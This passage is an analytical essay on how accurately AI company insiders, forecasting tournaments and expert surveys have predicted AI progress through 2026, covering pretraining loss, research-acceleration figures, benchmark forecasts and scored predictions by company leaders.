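In late 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o, released in May 2024. OpenAI's published losses largely support this. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little, and pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The main exception is GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025 whose loss was about as low as that of GPT-5.5 a year later. OpenAI had therefore completed at least one big run, so SemiAnalysis's claim depends on the qualifier "broadly deployed".

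Even if the loss is flat, a company may have used better methods to train a smaller, cheaper model with the same loss as the old one. OpenAI could therefore have made progress in pretraining during 2025 that the chart does not show.

Some people went further and concluded that pretraining itself was reaching its limits. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, told Sequoia Capital that he expected it to hit diminishing returns in 2025 while reasoning took over. He was roughly right about OpenAI's products that year, but anyone who took this as a forecast for 2026 would have missed the steepest fall in the record. Raschka did better using only public information. He had been saying for a year that pretraining was not plateauing, only boring.

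Outsiders who followed OpenAI closely had most of the information needed to explain METR's break. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the break fits what people already knew. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that the next big improvement followed five or six months later, which leaves enough time for another large run. OpenAI might have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

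The forecast depends heavily on which explanation is right. If the recent pace continues, loss will fall by another 0.16 over the next year. If 2026 was mostly catching up, a better guide is the average over the whole four years, which is about 0.05 a year based on METR's two lines. Don't Worry About the Vase notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and an unreleased model on OpenAI's chart, which METR left out of its fit, so the fast stretch had not clearly ended by November.

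OpenAI's staff saw the break as it happened, nine months before the publication, and could probably have predicted some of it earlier from small runs. An outsider in late 2025 could know that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, but not that the company was about to fix it.

### From loss to ability

Forecasting a model's loss is much less useful than forecasting what the model can do. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens matter very little. Suppose a model improves on only one token in a hundred, where the probability it gives to the right answer rises from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by 0.022, the same as in a year of OpenAI's slow period. The model becomes far more useful if those tokens decide whether a program works, but users might not notice the same fall in loss if it comes from predicting every token 2% better.

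When OpenAI published its chart, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI can use a scaling law to predict the next model's loss, but it still has to train the model to find out whether the model can, for example, hack into a bank.

Later stages of training also make forecasting harder. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That 22-point difference is about 17 months of progress at the pace since April 2024, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. An insider relying on loss alone would have predicted little or no progress. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that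 it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

Ivanov tried to measure how much AI progress is not reflected in a base model's loss. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's index score from its base model's loss and its release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight scores overall rose by 13.3 points a year, so improvements that don't show up in loss account for about half of the pace. A forecaster who knew every future base model's loss exactly but ignored these other improvements would predict only about half the actual pace.

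It is far from certain that this share applies to the leading closed models, as Ivanov himself says, and it could also change. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that it is unclear how far reinforcement learning and other later training can go without better base models. They find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, forecasters might learn very little about the most important developments from the next few years of loss measurements.

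A company could also make a capable model with a very high loss. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could be brilliant at everything else. The example is contrived, but a company that wanted its loss to make its models look less capable than they are might find subtler ways.

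### Counting what researchers do

Companies can also measure how much AI speeds up their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, covers the company's research organisation from January to August. Fortune (2026) called its account unusually granular.

At the start of the year, the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. Before June, agents ran for less total time than researchers worked. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI started counting in January 2025, though they also had much more computing power.

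Agents wrote research code, monitored training runs and answered technical questions, but very little of their output was high-level planning. Fewer people were posting in the channel where researchers ask other teams for help, and one team stopped holding office hours. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

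OpenAI concluded that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It also warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with these figures. As agents take over the easy parts of research, people spend more of their time on the parts agents can't do, and computing power may limit the rest.

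In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, there is a simple way to convert faster work into faster progress. It assumes that finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments in equal measure. If labour speeds up and computing power doesn't, methods then improve faster only by the square root of the speed-up. Better methods are also just one source of progress, alongside larger training runs. If they normally account for half of it,

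overall speed-up = ½ + ½ × √(labour speed-up)

A ninefold increase in labour would triple the pace at which methods improve and double overall progress. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra thinks doubling overall progress would now take a labour speed-up of about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own labour speed-up at about twelvefold.

With OpenAI's figures, the calculated speed-up depends heavily on how much a day of an agent's time is worth. If it is worth as much as a researcher's day, total labour is 4.1 times what it was and the formula gives a speed-up of 1.5. The speed-up is 1.3 if an agent's day is worth half a researcher's day, and 2.5 if it is worth five. OpenAI's post doesn't establish which value is right, and its staff may not know either.

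Outsiders can still learn a good deal from such a post. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that spending per researcher rose steeply in late July and guessed that this was when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The guess is reasonable, though a more expensive model would raise spending even if staff used it no more than the old one.

Outsiders can also use the post to work out part of how OpenAI divides its computing power. In the week after 7 August, when OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%. The amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI doesn't state Astra's share, but these figures imply that it was about a quarter just before the restriction, with other models using almost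 three times as much.

### When insiders read their own data differently

Google DeepMind also keeps an internal capability index. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that the index had risen at a steady rate and that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

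In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu said a major factor in recent gains was that AI models had helped build their successors (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

The two statements could both be true despite seeming to conflict. If discoveries are getting harder, AI's help might be keeping the index rising at its old rate when it would otherwise slow. Faster releases also needn't mean faster progress, since four models a year that each gain three points add the same twelve points as two that each gain six. Alternatively, things may have changed between October and late November, or an executive in an interview may have given the technology more credit than the company's analysts had. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the index itself.

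METR used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled in pace, and judged that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. In a later entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may simply have been later than OpenAI to get the full benefit of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. Outsiders could detect this change from public test scores. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders can't weigh them against nostalgebraist's explanation.

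The forecast depends on why the pace doubled. If reinforcement learning caused a one-time speedup, the next two years would bring as much progress as four years at the old pace. If AI is driving the speedup and the pace doubles again after a year, those two years would bring as much as six at the old pace.

Some of the disagreement between companies may reflect real differences between them. Google's progress could have stayed steady while Anthropic's doubled. In that case, an employee who assumes that the rest of the industry looks like their own company will forecast the frontier badly, however good the internal data. At Google, that employee would probably have expected too little progress in 2026. At OpenAI, an employee who in late 2025 knew only that the company's released models had made little progress in pretraining could have wrongly concluded, as some outsiders did, that pretraining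 was finished. Colleagues running the small experiments for the next model were much better placed to know that it wasn't.

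## How public surveys and tournaments have scored

Organisers have scored several large sets of outsiders' forecasts of AI progress. In most sets, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, though respondents to one survey came close for 2025. Forecasters overestimated some other things, such as computing hardware and public concern about AI.

### The first contests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four summers. For June 2022, forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The actual best score was 50.3%, almost entirely because of Google's model Minerva, which appeared around the deadline.

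Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. They were a little too high on MATH, where the best model scored 69.6%, and too low on MMLU, where GPT-4 scored 86.4%, but neither result surprised him much. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, was slightly more accurate. Hypermind's forecasters did worst because they had put very little probability on an MMLU score as high as GPT-4's. Two questions are too few to rank the forecasters with confidence.

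Metaculus started a larger tournament in 2019, with funding from Open Philanthropy. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of AI papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts were neither too high nor too low overall. Some of the overestimates had little to do with AI. For example, pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners made graphics chips expensive.

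The forecasts were also not very informative. On numerical questions, they typically gave the true value about 1.6 times as much probability as someone who thought every value in the range equally likely (an average score of 0.7 bits). For all numerical questions on Metaculus, the figure was 4.5 times (2.17 bits). A Metaculus employee objected that many of the AI questions closed more than a year before anyone knew the answer, which is unusual on the site. That may explain some of the gap, but Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts made about two years ahead were worse than those made less than a year ahead.

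### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four AI questions:

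| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups thought these results unlikely, superforecasters especially. All four results depended on how quickly language models would improve, so the superforecasters' lower probabilities may reflect a single mistake about that pace. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the experts a figure about 65 times as high as the superforecasters', but this may overstate the experts' advantage.

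Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Superforecasters came closer on climate technology, for example. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts expected $3.50, and it actually cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while experts expected 0.60 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Expecting slow change seems to have made superforecasters less accurate on AI and more accurate on green technology. An overall score therefore depends a good deal on how many fast-moving subjects the organisers included.

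Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities and rare events, which did not happen. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

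Accuracy on these questions has not helped settle disagreements about the distant future. Participants who scored well gave about the same range of estimates of existential risk as those who scored badly. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

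### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about what would happen in 2025 (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results, says that most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience of AI, though usually no more than five years. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

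Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly close:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Best score after o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
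| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some of these errors look larger in log-odds. On that scale, respondents expected about half the progress that models made on Cybench and, counting from o3's score, about twice the actual progress on SWE-bench Verified.

On Cybench, many respondents said that companies would avoid reporting high scores, since a model that wins hacking competitions might attract unwelcome scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected companies to tune their models for the test and scores to rise quickly towards the ceiling. Epoch AI thinks these arguments for fast progress are sound and isn't sure why scores stopped near 80%.

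Two of the results are less certain than they appear in the table. The RE-Bench figure comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and other models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so the responses give a rough idea of how much early knowledge of a model improves forecasts. The median FrontierMath forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, while the median from after it was about 10% above. An OpenAI employee who knew o3's score in early December could have made the later, better forecast before anyone outside. The comparison is loose, because different people answered before and after, and FrontierMath was the benchmark that o3 changed most. Even o3's score was uncertain,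 since OpenAI's own test gave about 25% but the highest score Epoch AI later measured was 18.7%.

The timing also helps explain why the overall FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right. It combined early answers that were too low with a larger number of later answers that were too high.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were:

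| Risk area | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The three median forecasts that can be scored have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Many respondents wrongly doubted that models would soon give non-experts meaningful help in making biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's staff assign the ratings these questions asked about and decided to drop the persuasion category, so insiders probably had a large advantage.

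The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. AI Digest had shown respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the combined figure for December 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the later starting point. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the miss, and faster growth than respondents expected accounts for the rest. Finance staff at the companies would have known at least their own company's current revenue.

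Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the benchmarks, these ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average, which is excellent calibration, though it rests on only five outcomes. For revenue, the ranges contained the result just 58% of the time.

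Cotra came third, although she registered her forecasts a week before the o3 announcement. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts were somewhat too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and that she had "completely bombed" the revenue question, forecasting $17 billion. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, came 41st of 413 overall, but 8th of the 138 people who answered before the announcement. One former insider's rank is very little evidence about insiders in general.

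AI Digest ran a successor survey for 2026 with Kokotajlo's group. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a closing date of 25 January 2026 and listed questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The forecasts cover the whole year, so they had no final scores in early December.

In her personal forecasts for 2026, Cotra gave a median of 169 for the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored 166. She expected the three companies' annualised revenue to reach $110 billion in December. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had already reached $100 billion by July. Cotra had forecast nearly fourfold growth after underestimating revenue for 2025, but this still seems to have been too low.

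### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The survey will follow the forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public for three years, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. At launch, the expert group included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who worked on AI policy. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

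Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, has compared some of its forecasts with results. The table combines his figures with the institute's own:

| Measure | When panelists answered | Forecast for end of 2026 | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | From mid-2025 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | November–December 2025 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% |
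| 80% time horizon | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert), 3.5 hours (median superforecaster) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

Todd's FrontierMath forecasts were far too low, since models came close in 2026 to the 97% that Todd had forecast for 2030. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Some of the later rise may come from better marking, because a correct answer could have been marked wrong before the update. But models had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and Todd had forecast 32% for a year later.

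According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 33% at the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score just after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems at the time and that GPT-5.2 solved five, which a model could plausibly do with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The previous four best models had solved only one problem each. The question resolves on the highest score, so a lucky result still counts. Todd gives a higher figure for the end of 2025, 53%, which may come from a different set of problems. With either figure, the score arrived several years earlier than the median expert expected.

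The time-horizon forecasts are the clearest case of using the wrong growth rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best published 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. To reach the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December, it would have to double about every seven months, close to the long-run pace since 2019. At the faster pace METR had measured since 2023, it would reach almost six hours, about what Todd predicted.

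METR published its estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. But Anthropic had published the model's test results two weeks before the survey opened, so panelists could have known that a large improvement was coming. Secrecy alone can't explain their low forecasts.

Experts' long-term forecasts were also hard to reconcile with their short-term ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that models would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. If the horizon were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The corresponding median year was 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

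In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did. By the spring of 2026, they expected slightly faster progress than experts on time horizons, and their median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimates of the impact AI will have by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. People with good forecasting records may have started out too cautious about AI and then changed their minds faster.

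Panelists have done better on the wider economy. Todd notes that most correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. But they underestimated AI use at work. Most expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July.

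### The disputed scenario question

One of LEAP's most widely quoted results came from a badly presented question. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Someone who expected AI to stall had no scenario to choose, and the descriptions might have led others to expect more progress.

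An author of the institute's report replied that panelists had to choose the scenario that *best matched* their expectations, so the slow scenario also covered any slower progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The reply addresses the complaint about the missing option, but not the concern that the wording could influence people.

The post also identified an outright error. Panelists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not the probability of each scenario. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that every panelist will choose the rapid-progress scenario, and that otherwise none will. The average vote share the expert expects is 23%, but the most likely share is 0%. Either is a reasonable answer to the question, but only the average equals the expert's probability of rapid progress.

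The institute corrected its report in December 2025, after another critic, titotal, had made the same point. The report now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The error does not affect LEAP's forecasts of benchmark scores or time horizons.

### Famous open problems in mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In December 2024, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd.

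In September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though Todd cautions that formal validation could take several years. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an even more famous Millennium Prize problem. The researchers' median forecast was about 30 years away, but the Riemann hypothesis was proved in less than two.

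People who followed AI more closely did only slightly better. LEAP's median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. In January 2026, Cotra listed five things AI probably still couldn't do at the end of the year, including writing a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal, and expected to be right about four of them. By May, AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly the same distance apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician wrote that they would have recommended accepting the paper "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*.

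Forecasters had no trend to extend for these problems. In December 2024, AI had solved none of the Millennium Prize problems, which was consistent with forecasts of either two years or thirty. Forecasters had some warning from FrontierMath scores, but that benchmark's problems already had known answers. Todd admits expecting a larger gap between solving such problems and finding something new.

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports results for 49 open problems that Epoch AI collected and mathematicians graded by importance. By the autumn of 2026, AI had solved ten of them, five alone and five with human help. The ten were 6 of the 22 "moderately interesting" problems, 2 of the 18 that would be a "solid result", 1 of the 6 "major advances" and 1 of the 3 "breakthroughs". This small sample shows no sign that more important problems were reliably harder for AI, though it may have seemed natural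 to expect AI to progress from minor problems to famous ones.

The AI Impacts surveys may also produce unreliable dates. In 2023, the median forecast was 2047 when researchers were asked when machines would outperform people at every task, but 2116 when they were asked when every occupation would be automated. Some researchers may see a real difference between tasks and occupations, but it probably doesn't explain a 69-year gap. The 2047 estimate was also 13 years earlier than the estimate from the previous year's survey. The 2054 date for mathematics may therefore have been a quick guess rather than a considered forecast.

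With early access to the models, staff could have learned weeks or months before the public that a famous problem was about to be solved, but that head start can't account for most of a 28-year error. To avoid that error, outsiders needed a better understanding of how quickly AI was improving and what the improvement would lead to.

### Why the AI Digest respondents did well

AI Digest's respondents forecast only about a year ahead, while the 2022 tournament's participants forecast two or three years ahead on the AI questions, so a wrong growth rate led to larger errors in the tournament. The 2022 forecasts also came before ChatGPT, whereas AI Digest's respondents had seen the first reasoning models, and most answered after o3.

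These advantages can't be the whole explanation, because LEAP's panelists had them too. Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 was higher than most of the panel's. Months earlier, AI Digest's median respondent had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Most of LEAP's panelists therefore gave lower forecasts than that respondent, even though they had more recent evidence and were forecasting for a date a year later.

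The starting figures probably account for part of the difference. AI Digest showed people the best scores at the time and updated some of them a few weeks into the survey, after the o3 announcement. Someone who knew little about FrontierMath could start from 24% and estimate how much higher scores would go. The outdated revenue figure pulled forecasts down. But a correct starting figure isn't enough, since LEAP's panelists saw that the 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours and still underestimated its growth.

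Self-selection seems more important. People who read an AI newsletter and volunteer for a long survey are likely to know the benchmarks and how quickly scores have been rising. Many of LEAP's experts are distinguished in economics or policy and may have had little reason to follow programming tests. Superforecasters are good at using evidence, but they may not have spent much time on these questions either.

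Self-selection could also have raised scores by chance, if the survey attracted optimists just before a year of fast progress. There is some evidence against this, since respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmarks than those who expected it later. But all of them had chosen to take the survey, so even the more sceptical half may have been unusually well informed.

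Some of the success was probably luck. The survey covered five related benchmarks in a single year, and its errors on FrontierMath before and after o3 happened to balance. The survey's measure of success was also more forgiving than the 2022 tournament's. A median forecast of 62% for Cybench counts as a moderate miss, whereas the tournament's organisers reported how little probability people had given to what happened. The 2026 results will be a harder test because several kinds of progress sped up during the year.

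### Few of the experts were insiders

None of these surveys and tournaments directly compares company insiders with outsiders. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at conferences, most of whom don't work at the leading companies. The experts in the 2022 tournament were specialists in AI or other risks, and their higher probabilities on AI questions show the value of subject knowledge, not of access to unreleased models.

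LEAP comes closest to comparing insiders with outsiders, because 20 of its original 339 experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chip company Nvidia. The institute compared the forecasts of its computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists and found hardly any systematic differences. Only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. But these comparisons didn't measure accuracy, and nearly three quarters of the industry group worked outside those five companies. The institute plans to compare the accuracy of different expert groups as questions resolve, but it has published no accuracy figures for the industry group or for the 20 company employees.

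Scoring those 20 separately would be worthwhile, but it might understate what insiders know. OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining in the middle of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. One person who took part in both that tournament and Steinhardt's contest knew how GPT-4 had done on MMLU months before the public did, and so declined to answer the MMLU question. Company employees on LEAP may likewise skip questions they have secret information about, or answer without using it.

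## How forecasts by company leaders and staff have scored

Forecasting tournaments have included few insiders, so most evidence about insiders' forecasts comes from what company leaders and staff say in interviews, essays and policy papers. They rarely give a probability and often leave the key term undefined, so people who agree about what happened can still disagree about whether a prediction came true.

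### AI writing 90% of the code

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps nearly all of it within a year. The first forecast was therefore due by September 2025 at the latest, and the second in March 2026.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Counting every line written anywhere would make the prediction nearly meaningless, since a simple script can produce millions of lines that nobody needs. jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, thought a better measure would be the code that big technology companies merge into their products. She expected AI wrote less than 90% of that code and judged the prediction false. A commenter who checked the interview found that Amodei had been talking about jobs, and guessed he meant economically useful code.

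Other people have applied the prediction to Anthropic alone. It seems to have failed there too, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from autumn 2025. Redwood guessed that AI was writing more than half but less than 90% of the code Anthropic's staff committed.

Amodei therefore missed the September deadline on any sensible reading, though perhaps not by long. By October 2026, AI was writing most of Google's production code, though that could still be less than 90%. In any case, the share of code written by AI would have been a poor guide to productivity. In autumn 2025, when Claude was already writing much of their code, Anthropic's employees estimated that it sped up their work by only 20% to 40%.

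### Agents joining the workforce

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote on his blog in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard, counts both this prediction and Amodei's as misses.

The results differed a lot between kinds of work. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it showed the agent booking a trip. But *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that agents for everyday tasks struggled to attract users that year. Programmers adopted agents much faster. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

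Altman's prediction came true if a few software teams working with coding agents are enough, but not if agents had to change the output of companies in general. The word "may" also makes the prediction very hard to score, because even if agents had failed completely, Altman could have said that he had only called it possible.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said "we absolutely may be quite wrong about" these dates. Redwood Research found it unclear whether the dates were predictions or ambitious goals.

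In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. Its published figures fit its own definition of an intern, which assumes human direction. Agents usually still needed help with the longer tasks they completed, so they would not meet a definition that required working alone for an afternoon. OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and graded the result, so outsiders must rely mostly on the company's word that it met the goal.

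OpenAI was much too cautious about scientific discoveries. In late 2025 it wrote that it expected AI in 2026 "to be capable of making very small discoveries", and that it was pretty confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In September 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and by October, as Todd notes, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's forecast for 2026 was literally true, since a system that makes large discoveries can also make small ones, but the company expected the more significant ones at least 15 months too late.

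### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic made the boldest official forecast in a March 2025 post about its policy recommendations to the White House, writing that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". These systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as an office worker does, and work on their own for days or weeks. In an earlier essay, Amodei had described millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

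The company stated this forecast with varying confidence. In the essay, Amodei wrote only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. In its recommendations, the company said that it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also that someone would build it during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. "We expect" suggests a probability above 50%, while "could" might mean 25%. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view.

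The deadline has not passed. Redwood Research proposes treating the forecast as clearly false if it has not come true by the start of July 2027, a generous reading of "early 2027". Amodei's essay gave proving unsolved theorems as one example of what the AI would be able to do, and AI has now proved some of the most famous ones. It is much less clear that AI matches the best people in most other fields. In November, Epoch AI tried six models on its own research work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

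One commenter on jessicata's list reads Anthropic's forecast more narrowly, as predicting AI that could do work that takes a Nobel Prize winner hours, days or perhaps weeks, but not discoveries that take years. This would make the forecast easier to meet, but harder to judge in fields where people can't check a few days' work the way they can check a proof.

### Redwood's case against it

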